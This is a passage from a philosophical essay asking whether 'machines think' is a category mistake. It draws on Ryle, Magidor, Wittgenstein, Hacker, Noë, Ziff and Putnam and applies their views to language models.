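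Ryle thought that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless, and most linguists still seem to agree. This fits how the sentences strike us, but the sentence about the next room is a problem for this view too. Its meaning doesn't depend on what is in the room, so if it is meaningful when a mathematician is there, it is meaningful when a computer is. Reports of belief, such as "Masley believes that language models think", are also a problem. That sentence clearly means something, and if the meaning of a sentence is built from the meanings of its parts, "language models think" must mean something as well.

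Those who call "the machine thinks" meaningless can reply that some grammatical combinations of meaningful words may have no meaning. They then need a theory that gives meanings to "the mathematician is reasoning" and "the program is running" but not to "the program is reasoning". A rule that combines the meanings of subjects and verbs will give all three sentences a meaning unless someone adds an exception.

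Some philosophers hold that a category mistake has a meaning but makes no claim, perhaps because the context doesn't settle what "green" would mean when applied to a number. Magidor answers with the example "This pen is green. So is the number two." The first sentence settles what "green" means, and the second reuses that meaning. "The mathematician is reasoning about the proof. So is the program" would work the same way.

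Another view is that a category mistake makes a claim that is neither true nor false. Against this, Magidor uses an argument from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, which relies on two principles:

- The claim that *p* is true if and only if *p*.
- The claim that *p* is false if and only if not *p*.

Suppose the claim "the program is reasoning" is neither true nor false. Since it isn't true, the first principle implies that the program is not reasoning. Since it isn't false, the second implies that it is not the case that the program is not reasoning. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone who believes that some claims are neither true nor false has to give up one of the principles or some of the logic.

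García-Carpintero thinks that defenders can reasonably give up the principles for problem cases, such as "this is red" said while pointing at nothing. Paradoxes like "this sentence is false" may be another reason to restrict them. Some linguistic evidence also supports the view. James Shaw noticed that when we hear that Bob "uprooted everything in his yard and burned it", we take "everything" to cover the trees but not a pile of planks. Perhaps we leave out the planks because "Bob uprooted the planks" would be neither true nor false. But we don't always restrict "everything" in this way. If Xerxes put away only the cables on his desk and left the books, it is false that he "untangled and put away everything", even though nobody can untangle a book. This view is more defensible than the first two, but it is still open to doubt.

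### Magidor's own explanation

"George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, meaning the speaker takes this for granted and doesn't assert it. Magidor thinks that "is green" likewise presupposes that its subject has a colour. "The number two is green" sounds odd because we don't accept that numbers have colours. Since presuppositions usually survive negation, this account explains why "the number two isn't green" is just as odd. It also explains why "if numbers have colours, then the number two is green" is less odd, since the "if" clause makes the presupposition explicit.

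On Magidor's account, a sentence that sounds like a category mistake is still meaningful and either true or false. It sounds odd because of what the people in the conversation take for granted, and they may be wrong. Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, suggests that "space-time is curved" would have sounded like a category mistake before the theory of relativity, although it was already true.

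Magidor also argues that these presuppositions aren't about what general kind of thing the subject is. For example, "is prime" presupposes something more like "is either prime or composite" than "is a number". A mathematician can explain that polynomials are prime or composite too, and then call one prime without sounding odd, even though everyone still knows that a polynomial isn't a number.

By the same argument, "is reasoning" may presuppose that its subject can reason, but it probably doesn't presuppose that the subject is human or alive. If so, people who find "the program is reasoning about the proof" odd do so because they already believe that programs can't reason. They may be right, but the oddness isn't evidence for their belief, because the belief produced it.

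García-Carpintero accepts that presuppositions explain why category mistakes sound odd, but objects to Magidor's remark that they are "presumably" false. We know what would count as finding out whether Mallory reached the summit of Everest, even if nobody ever does, but it is hard to see what would count as finding out whether two is green. The objection has less force for programs, because we could at least find out whether a program works through the steps of a proof or copies it from memory. People would still disagree about how much that settles whether the program thinks.

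*The Presuppositional Account of Category Mistakes* (2017) objects that Magidor's explanation doesn't cover every category mistake, and rejects two of her arguments that category mistakes are meaningful. Magidor also admits in her encyclopedia entry that it is hard to say what distinguishes category mistakes from other sentences with failed presuppositions, such as "the king of France is bald". And a philosopher can accept her explanation of why category mistakes sound odd while holding that a failed presupposition leaves a sentence neither true nor false. Magidor rejects that combination, but agrees that it makes very similar predictions about which sentences sound odd.

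### Testing the sentence about the program

Wittgenstein compared asking whether a machine thinks with asking whether the number 3 has a colour. We can check how close the comparison is without first deciding which explanation of category mistakes is correct.

**Can anyone believe it?** If people sincerely believe a claim, that is some evidence that it isn't a category mistake. Hardly anyone believes that the number two is blue, but Masley sincerely believes that current models think, and *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026) describes others who infer from success in Turing's conversation test that LLMs show signs of thinking. This evidence is not conclusive, because people can believe confused things. Ryle thought that most philosophers believed in the ghost in the machine, which he considered a category mistake.

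Ryle's visitor would presumably stop looking for the university once someone explained what a university is, but the dispute about LLMs has not ended that way. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some people credit the models' performance to human-like cognitive capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The two sides offer rival explanations of the same behaviour, which a category mistake such as "the number two is blue" would not call for.

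**Does the negation sound equally odd?** "The number two isn't blue" sounds about as odd as "the number two is blue". But "the crow isn't reasoning, it found the trick by accident" is an ordinary remark, like those Lloyd Morgan made about his dog. "The program isn't reasoning about the proof, it's copying one from its training data" also sounds ordinary, and could be true of one program and false of another. "The submarine isn't swimming" sounds more natural than "the submarine is swimming", which suggests that the oddness of the second sentence comes from how English uses the word "swim".

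García-Carpintero describes another test, which gives the critic some support. It detects presuppositions by checking whether a listener can object, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that…". If someone said, "The program isn't reasoning about the proof yet, it's still loading," a listener could naturally reply, "Wait a minute, I had no idea that programs could reason." So the sentence does seem to presuppose something controversial, as "the number two isn't blue" does. But the speaker could answer by describing what the program does.

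We can imagine a thinking robot, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out, whereas it is hard to say what we would be imagining if we tried to picture a blue number rather than a blue numeral. This is only weak evidence that "the machine thinks" is not a category mistake, since stories and dreams are full of category mistakes. Magidor's examples include a tree that loved a little boy and a dream about a pregnant toothbrush. But a writer can fill in the details of the robot's reasoning, such as how it found and repaired a gap in a proof. The critic will say that this describes only behaviour, but novelists often give us little more when they describe a detective's reasoning.

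The oddness of a category mistake can fade in the right context. Even "two is green" can sound acceptable in lectures defending the view that numbers have colours. Such sentences differ in how easily listeners go along with what they presuppose. Magidor observes that "this rock is thinking about the theory of relativity" isn't as bad as the same sentence about a number. "The program is thinking about the theory of relativity" is surely better than either.

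The critic argues instead that the oddness fades because the word has changed its meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that AI researchers give everyday mental words technical senses and can retreat to those senses when the ordinary ones become inconvenient. One of its examples is a paper that puts "reasoning" in scare quotes in its text but not in its title. If researchers mean less by "reasoning" than the public does, "the program is reasoning" may have become acceptable only because it now means less.

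Ryle thought it would be a poor joke to say that three things are rising, namely the tide, hopes and the average age of death. His example suggests a test for machine thought. If "reasoning" means something quite different for programs than for people, "the mathematician and the program are both reasoning about the proof" should sound like the same sort of joke. It probably doesn't to many English speakers, although people who work with these systems may no longer notice the joke.

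Even a slight shift in meaning would not have troubled Ryle much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he thought most expressions vary in meaning with context, and that the ideas they express are related, as "different inflections of the same root". "Reasoning" might vary in this way when applied to people, crows and programs, without anyone making a mistake.

### The denial is no better off

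People who call "machines think" a category mistake usually add that machines don't think, as the Associated Press did. Under most explanations of category mistakes, they can't assert that denial as true.

| If category mistakes are… | "Machines think" is… | "Machines do not think" is… |
|---|---|---|
| ungrammatical | ungrammatical | ungrammatical |
| meaningless | meaningless | meaningless |
| neither true nor false | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |
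| failures of presupposition that still have a truth value | odd and presumably false | odd and presumably true |

Adding "not" to a meaningless sentence doesn't give it a meaning. Ryle seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that certain relations between institutions "cannot be asserted or denied" to hold between an institution and the British Constitution. So a consistent follower of Ryle who thought "machines think" was a category mistake would refuse to say either that machines think or that they don't.

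A critic who wants "machines don't think" to be *true* can adopt Magidor's explanation or say that "machines think" is an ordinary false sentence. Either way, the critic has to show that machines can't think, because a sentence that sounds odd may still be true.

The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang argue that LLMs don't think, because they would be rational if they did, and they aren't. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) replies that someone who infers badly is still thinking. Both sides treat "LLMs think" as a claim with consequences, and Stoljar and Zhang say their premise about rationality is not true by definition. Their denial can therefore be true, but that depends on how LLMs make inferences, if they make any.

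*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) comes closer to alleging a category mistake. It argues that standard definitions of reasoning are "incommensurable with transformer computations" (transformers are the kind of network behind most LLMs). But its argument depends on how these networks compute. It describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, roughly a rule that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. It is fair to ask whether such a rule can amount to reasoning, but the objection might not apply to a machine that worked differently.

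### Rejecting the whole way of speaking

The critic's best reply is that someone who says "machines do not think" is rejecting the phrase "machines think" rather than describing machines, much as someone who says "Jill is not happy, she is elated!" is rejecting the word "happy" as too weak. Linguists call this metalinguistic negation. It would let a critic protest that "machines don't think, they compute" while holding that "machines think" is nonsense.

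The comparison with Jill causes a problem for the critic. Anyone who is elated is happy, so "Jill is not happy", read literally, contradicts "she is elated", and we look for another reading. The philosopher Almotahari argues that a negation can be metalinguistic only when the literal reading would produce this kind of conflict. "Machines don't think" would then have to conflict with "they compute", which it does only if whatever computes also thinks, and the critic denies that.

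Magidor's entry mentions a possible defence of a similar argument about statues and lumps of clay. If a sentence is neither true nor false, it can't be true together with any other sentence, and in that sense it conflicts with all of them. But a critic who uses this defence has to assume that "machines do not think" is neither true nor false, which is part of what the critic set out to show.

Even if Almotahari is wrong, the reply helps the critic less than it seems to. Jill *is* happy, and the speaker objects only to the word "happy". In the same way, we might reject "the program is reasoning" as misleading even if some programs do reason. A critic who means only this can't then argue from "machines don't think" to "no machine has ever understood a proof", because that argument works only if "machines don't think" is an ordinary denial.

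The critic would do better to give up "machines do not think" and say that the sentence "machines think" has no meaning. This is a claim about a sentence, so the critic can assert it consistently. If it is true, nothing a machine does could be evidence that it thinks, which is step 4. But the critic then has to explain how "whatever is in the next room is reasoning about the proof" loses its meaning when the room turns out to contain a computer.

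*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that we should read statements about mental states literally unless someone offers a more plausible account of what they mean. People who work with these programs say that a program has overlooked a case or misunderstood a definition, and their colleagues check and sometimes disagree. A critic who thinks such remarks are meaningless has to explain what the colleagues are checking.

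## Wittgenstein on what we say thinks

People who hold that the meaning of "think" excludes machines often appeal to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared a thinking machine to a coloured number. He also wrote that we describe only "a human being and what is like one" as thinking. A machine isn't a human being, but it may be like one, so either side could cite this remark.

### Toothache and the number 3

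The comparison with a number comes from the *Blue Book*, notes that Wittgenstein dictated in the 1930s. He suggests there that thinking is essentially "operating with signs", which we do with the hand when we think by writing and with the mouth when we think by speaking. In his example of operating with words, a grocer receives a slip of paper marked "six apples", finds the shelf whose label matches "apple", counts to six and takes one apple at each number. An engineer could easily build a machine that did this.

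Wittgenstein expects the reader to object that thinking is a private event in consciousness, not something a hand does. He hears this objection in the question "Could a machine think?" and compares that question with "Can a machine have toothache?" We want to answer that a machine can't, and he says this impossibility is "a logical one", not a conclusion drawn from checking many machines and never finding one with toothache. By contrast, when we say that an iron nail can't scratch glass, we are reporting experience, and a nail that scratched glass would prove us wrong.

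Later in the book he says that the sentence "A machine thinks" "seems somehow nonsensical", as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. He contrasts asking whether a machine can think with asking, a hundred years earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. People who asked about the gas just didn't know of a machine that could do it.

Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, offer two readings of this passage. On the straightforward reading, Wittgenstein holds that whether machines can think is a conceptual question that science can't settle. On the other, he wants to know why the sentence strikes us as absurd when there is nothing absurd about a machine that produces the outward signs of thinking. The second reading fits the context better, because Wittgenstein writes that the sentence *seems* nonsensical and goes on to blame "trouble caused by our way of expression".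 He was describing a puzzle, so the passage is weak evidence that he considered machine thought nonsense.

Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein discusses a diviner who claims to feel in his hands that there is water three feet under the ground. Wittgenstein would reply that he doesn't know what this means, although he knows what "three feet" and "feel" mean. But the claim would make sense if the diviner had learned to estimate depths by digging whenever he had the feeling. Perhaps someone could also give "the machine thinks" a clear meaning by explaining when to say it and when to deny it.

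### Criteria

Wittgenstein returned to the question in the posthumous *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In §359 he asks whether a machine could think, and then whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it "surely comes as close as possible" to being one. In §360 a voice insists that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein asks whether that is an empirical statement, answers "No", and adds his remark about human beings and what is like them.

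He intends it as a remark about grammar, by which he means the rules for using a word, including what we count as finding out whether the word applies. "Bishops move diagonally" is a rule of chess in this sense. It isn't a summary of how bishops have moved so far, so moving one straight up the board wouldn't refute it.

The rules for a word involve what Wittgenstein calls criteria. Suppose doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is then a criterion of angina, because it is part of what "angina" means. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany the bacillus. Similarly, we learn the word "toothache" partly by seeing people hold their cheeks. If we later noticed that people with toothache also had a red patch on the cheek, the patch would be a symptom. We could justify relying on the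 patch by citing past cases, but if someone asked why holding the cheek indicates toothache, we would soon be able to cite only a convention.

Wittgenstein didn't think most words have neat criteria. Doctors use the names of diseases without deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He says that calling such a word defective would be like denying that his reading lamp gives real light because the light has no sharp edge.

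The criteria for thinking are largely what people say and do. We judge whether people are talking silently to themselves by what they tell us and how they otherwise behave (§344). In §330 Wittgenstein imagines a writer who tests the point of a pen, makes a face and carries on with a gesture of resignation. He also imagines someone taking measurements in a way that would lead an onlooker to say the person had worked out, without words, that two things equal to a third are equal to each other.

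This makes step 4 of the argument for the human-only thesis harder to defend. According to that step, no performance by a machine could be evidence of thought. A defender who relies on Wittgenstein to claim that "the machine thinks" breaks the rules for "think" must also accept that those rules connect the word with behaviour. The defender can reply that behaviour is a criterion only in the right surroundings. As Wittgenstein points out, we don't say that a parrot or a gramophone talks to itself, although both can produce sentences. This is a good reply, but the defender then has to describe the right surroundings and show that no machine could have them.

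Livengood and Sytsma argue that questions about grammar are empirical, because if a word's meaning is its use, we can study it through experiments and large collections of text. In a small survey, they found that about 26% of respondents said a machine could think, while 48% of another group said a robot could. Everyone in the second group agreed that robots are machines. Wittgenstein could accept these results, just as he could accept a survey of how chess players move bishops, which wouldn't turn the rule into a prediction. But a philosopher who claims to know what "we say" is also describing other speakers, and half of them may say something else.

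### Is the human being a boundary or an example?

On one reading of §360, the concept of thinking applies only to human beings, and saying that anything else "thinks" is a mistake or a figure of speech. On another, human beings are the central example from which we learn the word, and we can extend it to other things that are sufficiently similar.

In *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, Nyiri quotes philosophers who interpret Wittgenstein strictly. Stuart Shanker writes that it does not matter how well machines can simulate human behaviour, because the concept of consciousness "simply cannot be applied to a machine". Anthony Kenny complains that scientists apply human predicates to "insufficiently human-like objects". Kenny's complaint fits the paradigm reading at least as well as the strict one, since "insufficiently" suggests that a more human-like object might qualify.

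Nyiri thinks that Wittgenstein still treats machine thought as a confusion in §360, but also widens the range of things to which we apply the word "think". Wittgenstein ends the section by telling us to look at "to think" as a tool, and Nyiri points out that people can find new uses for a tool. Nyiri also quotes a 1931 notebook entry in which Wittgenstein says that he can imagine a machine that behaves in every detail like a person in pain, and that he could equally call another person's body a machine that has pains. If so, being a machine does not rule out pain or thought.

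**Dolls and spirits.** Wittgenstein mentions that we say of dolls, "and no doubt of spirits too", that they think. Dolls are easy to reconcile with the boundary reading, because a child who says a doll is thinking hasn't discovered anything about it. In §282 he calls the ascription of pain to dolls a secondary use of the concept, and compares it with children playing at trains, whose game depends on what they know about real trains.

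Spirits are harder to explain away, because people who believe in them mean what they say. A villager who thinks that a dead grandfather is planning revenge is probably wrong, but we understand the belief, and "planning" has its usual meaning. The spirit is like a human being in what it wants and remembers. So "thinks" can apply literally, even if falsely, to something that has no body and isn't biologically alive.

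Wittgenstein's other remarks conflict with drawing the boundary at the human species. In §284 he asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, which seems no more possible than a number having them. But when we look at a wriggling fly, "pain seems able to get a foothold". A fly looks very unlike a person, so a small likeness in behaviour is apparently enough for pain. Other words require more. In §357, for example, he observes that we don't say a dog may be talking to itself.

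On the paradigm reading, we need to ask about each word separately. A bee that finds an easier way to roll a ball is like a person solving a problem, but isn't much like a person composing a speech. The boundary reading can include the bee only by moving the boundary, and its defenders then need a principle for deciding where to stop.

A fluent chatbot is a difficult case for both readings. The boundary reading excludes it, but so far without a reason. The paradigm reading doesn't clearly include it. A chatbot answers unfamiliar questions and corrects its mistakes, as a thinking person does and a gramophone doesn't, but it has no face and has never been a baby. In §385 Wittgenstein imagines a tribe who calculate only in their heads and have never done sums aloud or on paper. He wonders whether we would still want to call this "calculating in the head", or whether the case would "gravitate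 towards another paradigm". The chatbot may be a similar case, enough like us that we are inclined to say it thinks, but different enough that we hesitate.

In a case like this, a decision about how to use the word may be reasonable without being required. In the *Blue Book* Wittgenstein notes that mathematicians once said the equation x² = −1 had no solution, and that we now say it has two, ±√−1. Either way of speaking can be acceptable, but the mathematicians who introduced the new numbers had to say how to add and multiply them. Someone who extends "thinks" to chatbots should likewise say what follows from it, for instance whether a chatbot that thinks a theorem is true must be able to defend it.

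### Hacker on machines and brains

P. M. S. Hacker, an Oxford philosopher and one of Wittgenstein's best-known interpreters, argues in *Men, minds and machines* (1990) that many psychological expressions apply literally or primarily only to human beings and creatures that behave like them. He connects the English word "mind" mainly with intellect and will, as in "I have half a mind to resign", which expresses a strong temptation. Machines have only the purposes that people designed them to fulfil. Hacker also observes that a machine is a body but, unlike a living creature, doesn't *have* one. He uses quotation marks when he writes that chess machines "beat" masters and computers "calculate".

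Hacker allows for creatures other than humans, so he isn't defending the human-only thesis. His phrase "literally or primarily" covers two different claims. The word "leg" applies primarily to animals, but a table literally has legs. Likewise, even if "calculates" applies primarily to people, a computer might still literally calculate.

The fact that machines are designed isn't enough to support the argument about purposes. Breeders developed sheepdogs to herd, but a sheepdog also wants to herd, and will try to round up children if there are no sheep. The argument depends on whether machines want anything, and perhaps none do. In that case, we could say that machines have no minds in Hacker's sense, which includes the will. It wouldn't follow that they can't infer or calculate, unless those activities also require wanting something.

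Hacker and the neurophysiologist M. R. Bennett extended the argument to brains in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. *Peter Hacker tells James Garvey that neuroscientists are talking nonsense* is an interview about Hacker's view that human beings think and their brains don't. Descartes credited thinking to an immaterial mind, and Hacker thinks neuroscientists who credit it to grey matter have only replaced one part of the person with another. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. When a tennis player wins a match, for example, it would be odd to say that her arm won it. Wittgenstein makes a similar point in §286. When someone's hand hurts, we comfort the person rather than the hand, and we look into the person's face.

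A philosopher commenting on Leiter Reports (2013), a philosophy blog, replied that "the brain thinks" is obviously meaningful, so any criterion that makes it meaningless must be wrong. Calling the sentence meaningless does seem too strong. Wittgenstein is less strict in the *Blue Book*, where he says that thinking is an activity of the writing hand, the larynx and the head, provided that we understand the grammar of such statements. He worries that we will take one of these for the *real* seat of thinking. Bennett and Hacker can keep this warning and stop calling the sentence nonsense.

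If they are right that brains don't think, the reason must be that a brain is only part of a person, since a living human brain is both human and alive. The same reason applies to a computer chip or to the file of numbers that makes up a language model, because each is part of a larger system. It doesn't apply to a complete robot, which isn't part of anyone. To exclude the robot, we would need to show that it isn't enough like a human being, and the argument about parts and wholes can't show that.

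The argument also weakens one case for machine thought, which is that artificial neural networks probably think because they work somewhat like brains. If brains don't think, a network's similarity to a brain is no reason to believe that the network thinks. But people can't think without their brains, and a network that did the same job inside a robot might enable the robot to think.

### Which likeness?

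Turing's test relies on machines resembling people in conversation, and today's chatbots do so considerably. Nyiri quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1969 that a computer whose only input and output was verbal would be blind to the meaning of what was written. It might comment that the Taj Mahal must be very beautiful, but asking "Take me there; I want to see for myself" would be a hoax unless it could perceive things. Dennett later called such programs "bedridden". This is a reasonable objection to relying on conversation alone, but engineers can address it. In a 1948 report, Turing suggested giving a machine cameras, microphones and wheels and letting it "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself.

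Bodily expression matters a great deal in the *Investigations*. Wittgenstein imagines being told that a chair is thinking to itself, and says we would want to know how the chair is supposed to be like a human being, for example whether its head is at the top of the back (§361). In §281 he writes that we can say something has sensations, sees, hears or is conscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like)" one.

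That list doesn't include thinking, and the omission may be important. We recognize pain by winces and groans, and it is hard to imagine what pain would be in something that couldn't show it. We recognize reasoning more by its results. A mathematician who receives a proof by post can tell that its author reasoned carefully without knowing what the author looks like. Thinking therefore seems to require less bodily resemblance to humans than pain does, so an argument that machines can't have toothache doesn't automatically show that they can't think.

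The most demanding answer is that the likeness has to be a shared way of living. In §337 Wittgenstein writes that an intention is embedded in "human customs and institutions", so that nobody could intend to play chess if there were no such game. Otto Neumaier, whom Nyiri quotes, argues that thinking and understanding are inseparably tied to human life. Neumaier concludes that AI could achieve its aims only after a radical change in our form of life. Gardavski (2022), in *Wittgenstein and LaMDA*, uses Wittgenstein's later work to resist treating the way an AI determines the meaning of words as like the work of a human being. (LaMDA was a Google chatbot.)

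Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, points out that Wittgenstein's famous phrase "form of life" occurs only three times in the *Investigations* and isn't a pivotal concept there. He considers it a minor signpost towards an anthropological view of language, in which speaking is part of what people do together. That view explains why a word like "promise" needs a community, but not how much of the community's life a speaker has to share. A hermit who grew up among people can still reason, and so could an alien with very different customs.

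Shared life may also matter because it shapes our attitudes towards others. According to *Human Beings and Automatons*, Wittgenstein distinguished an attitude towards a human being from an opinion about one. He could say that someone was an automaton, as a physiology teacher might, and go on treating the person as before. An opinion can be wrong, but he asks what an error would look like here. We don't normally conclude from evidence that our friends can think, and a demand for proof would be strange. But this doesn't show that we would be right to withhold the same attitude from a machine, and people who work beside one for years might come to treat it as a thinker without ever deciding to.

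### Noë's argument that computers do nothing

In *Rage against the machine*, an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Alva Noë gives a recent version of the argument from our way of living. He writes that computers "don't actually do anything", or even compute. In his view, we do things with them, and any intelligence we associate with a calculator or a pencil belongs to the people who use it or invented it. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* takes him to mean that computers are not autonomous. A dishwasher, for example, cleans the dishes but has no interest in whether they are clean.

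Noë's main idea is that people's activities are "entangled" with criticism of those activities. Learning the piano means submitting to a machine of about 12,000 parts, which determines how we hold our hands and which notes we can play. If we could submit completely, we would become player pianos, but we can't, and Noë thinks music comes out of the struggle. Similarly, when we talk, we ask each other "What do you mean?" and "How can you say that?", and these arguments about how to talk are part of talking and change the language. Noë thinks someone who only followed the rules of a language would have at most the shell of human speech, and that this is all LLMs have. In his view, computers make moves in games that matter to us, but they have no concerns of their own and invent no new games.

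Noë blames Turing for hiding the difference. Turing's test replaces speech, which Noë compares to dancing, with typed text. A computer can handle typed text because it consists of a fixed set of symbols. The test also treats conversation as a game with clear rules and a score. Noë replies that even a game involves more than rules and a score for the people who play it, since a child at a chess tournament may be sick with nerves.

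Siddharth Muthukrishnan, a reader of Leiter Reports (2024), reconstructed the argument as saying that human cognition is entangled, that computer cognition isn't, and that an entity must have entangled cognition to think or do anything. Muthukrishnan objected that the last premise is far too strong, because it implies that much of what people do isn't thinking or doing. Someone adding up a restaurant bill is thinking, but usually isn't reflecting on the norms of arithmetic.

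Noë can answer this because he says only that our activity is always "at least potentially" a site of conflict, and the person with the bill could stop and ask whether splitting it equally is fair. The bees are still a problem for him, because a bee that takes the closer ball presumably can't wonder whether ball-rolling is worthwhile. If thinking requires that ability, bees don't think, and it is doubtful whether babies do.

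Noë also takes a less demanding idea from the philosopher of biology Hans Jonas. Living things are irritable, meaning that the world disturbs them and they have to reorient themselves to carry on. Bees and babies certainly qualify. But this kind of disturbance is much simpler than arguing about words, and Noë needs a separate reason to think that no machine could have it. The claim that computers invent no new games or languages is empirical, and a program that invented a good game would count against it. If Noë replied that such a program still had no concerns of its own, his case would depend on whether something has to be alive to have concerns.

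## The argument that only living things have minds

People who accept that crows and bees think can still exclude machines by widening the human-only thesis to say that only living things have minds. This life-necessity thesis seems less arbitrary than a rule about one species, because hunger, pain and fear are all connected to staying alive. It would also give Noë a reason to say that no machine could have concerns of its own.

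The writer Wesley J. Smith gave a popular version of this argument when he explained why he thinks robots will never be conscious: "We are alive, for example. Robots would not be." In *Singer Versus Smith on “Robot Rights” and Human Exceptionalism*, Smith quotes a reply by Peter Singer and a co-author, who complained that Smith hadn't explained what distinguishes living things from nonliving ones.

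It is hard to define life in a way that excludes every possible machine. Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, counts something as alive if it has enough of the features listed in biology textbooks, such as having cells, feeding, growing, reproducing and containing DNA. A silicon robot would fail most of these tests. But Long also thinks we would be justified in crediting humanoid aliens with minds even if their biology were quite unlike ours, so DNA can't be essential. Other definitions of life mention only what a system does, such as continually rebuilding its own parts, and an engineer might one day build a machine that does this.

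### Ziff's argument about robots

The philosopher Paul Ziff defended the life-necessity thesis in "The Feelings of Robots", which appeared in the journal Analysis in January 1959. His argument has three premises:

1. Robots are mechanisms.
2. Mechanisms are not alive.
3. Only living creatures can literally have feelings.

It follows that robots can't literally have feelings. Ziff meant this as a conceptual claim. He wrote that a robot can break down but can't be dead. Long explains that Ziff thought "feels tired" applies literally only to living creatures, so "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction unless we mean it figuratively.

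Ziff's title mentions only feelings, but he extended the argument to thought. He held that robots "may calculate but they will not literally reason", just as they may take things without literally borrowing them. Borrowing requires more than taking something, since the borrower has to intend to return it. It is less clear what reasoning requires beyond what a robot could do. Hacker, who also appealed to ordinary English, put even "calculate" in quotation marks when he wrote about computers. Both philosophers paid close attention to English usage but disagreed about which words literally apply to machines, so the rules of English probably don't settle the question.

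Ziff also argued that we cannot learn anything about a robot's feelings from its behaviour, because its maker could have given it any behaviour. An engineer could build a robot that acts exhausted after lifting a feather or cries out when someone strokes it. So when a robot acts tired after a long day's work, we learn only what its maker wanted. Ziff concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about their makers.

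J. J. C. Smart answered Ziff that April in *Professor Ziff on robots*. Philosophers have paid the debate little attention in recent years, but Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, thinks it is worth revisiting because Ziff's argument doesn't depend on any particular technology. A critic therefore has to show that one of its premises is false or unclear, rather than just build a cleverer robot.

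The word "mechanism" causes trouble for the first two premises. If a mechanism is any physical thing that works through the action of its parts, robots are certainly mechanisms, but beetles may be too, which would make premise 2 false. If nothing alive counts as a mechanism, premise 2 is true by definition, but we have to find out whether a robot is alive before we can call it a mechanism. Harnad makes a similar point about the word "machine" in *Can a machine be conscious?*. He thinks that toasters, cars and today's robots are almost certainly not conscious, but that whether machines in general can be conscious depends on what we mean by "machine".

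According to *can machines think*, people usually take a machine to be something that lacks consciousness, intelligence and will. If that is what the word means, machines don't think by definition, but what engineers build next may not be a machine. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* argues that both the slogan "living things are not machines" and its opposite are wrong and hold back progress.

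Premise 2 is doubtful for another reason. Suppose engineers built a robot that mined its own metal, replaced its worn parts and assembled copies of itself, with small errors that sometimes made a copy better at finding metal. After thousands of generations, the robots might have abilities no engineer had planned. We might hesitate to call them alive, but it would be odd to refuse only because they were made of metal.

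The philosopher Michael Scriven defended a view like Ziff's in 1953 but later gave it up. Long reports that Scriven imagined a robot that knew the great works of literature and could not utter a falsehood. If it said yes when asked whether it had feelings like those in the books, Scriven thought, we would have as much reason to believe it understood the question as we have with other people. But a robot that can't lie may still be mistaken about itself. Language models show little special insight into their own workings when researchers test them on grammar, so a sincere "yes" from a similar machine would be weak evidence of feeling.

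### Putnam's robot Oscar

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, examined the arguments on both sides and rejected nearly all of them. He imagined a robot called Oscar that is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws and kinds of states, such as beliefs and preferences, best explain the behaviour of both. Beings that obey the same psychological laws can still behave differently, as two people might when one has a worse temper.

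Oscar's parts don't have to resemble ours. If the human brain were simply a network of neurons with a certain program, a robot with a similar network of electronic switches would have the same psychology. Putnam didn't assume that this would make it conscious. The engineer Claude Shannon had built mechanical mice to model a theory of learning, and Putnam was willing to say that they had a psychology in his sense, although nobody thought they were alive or conscious.

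He asked whether Oscar has a sensation of red or only a "sensation" of red, in quotation marks. He discussed this as a question about consciousness, but he used that word as shorthand for having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits. So he was also asking whether Oscar could think about Vienna.

Putnam began by imagining a community of robots that don't know how they are built. When one of them sees something red, a switch called flip-flop 72 turns on inside it, and it says that the thing looks red. It can say this without having heard of flip-flops, just as an ancient Greek could report a headache without knowing about nerves. When robot scientists discover the switch, robot philosophers disagree about whether seeing red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on. Some argue that it isn't, because a robot can know that something looks red without knowing anything about its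 switches. People use the same argument to show that their own minds are not physical, and Putnam's point was that if it shows this about people, it also shows it about the robots.

The philosopher Kurt Baier objected that we report a sensation because we know we have it, whereas an internal state causes the robot to speak. Putnam replied that the robot's report could also depend on whether it "understands" the words and "wishes" to tell the other robots. These states would affect one another as understanding and wishing do in us, so a robot philosopher could repeat Baier's argument about itself.

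One common objection is that a robot is like a gramophone record, so when we laugh at its joke, we are really enjoying its programmer's wit. Putnam agreed that this would be true of a robot with a library of fixed routines, but said such a robot couldn't learn and so wouldn't have a human psychology. He asked us to imagine a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn baby and grows up among people. If it invents a joke, its programmer deserves credit for building a system that can produce jokes, but not for that joke.

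This reply also applies to language models. Their developers choose the training text and method but don't write the answers. A critic can still say that the wit belongs to the people who wrote the training text. That would be right for a memorized joke, but it is harder to defend for a new joke on a subject none of those people had heard of.

Another objection is that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it to behave in the opposite way. Putnam answered that a surgeon with enough knowledge might also change a criminal into a good citizen. If the patient could still learn and develop, and perhaps even return to crime, we wouldn't say that the surgeon had created a monster. Since Oscar has the same psychology as a human being, a programmer could change Oscar only as far as a surgeon could change one of us. Ziff's robot that acts exhausted after lifting a feather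 wouldn't obey human psychological laws, so it isn't evidence about Oscar.

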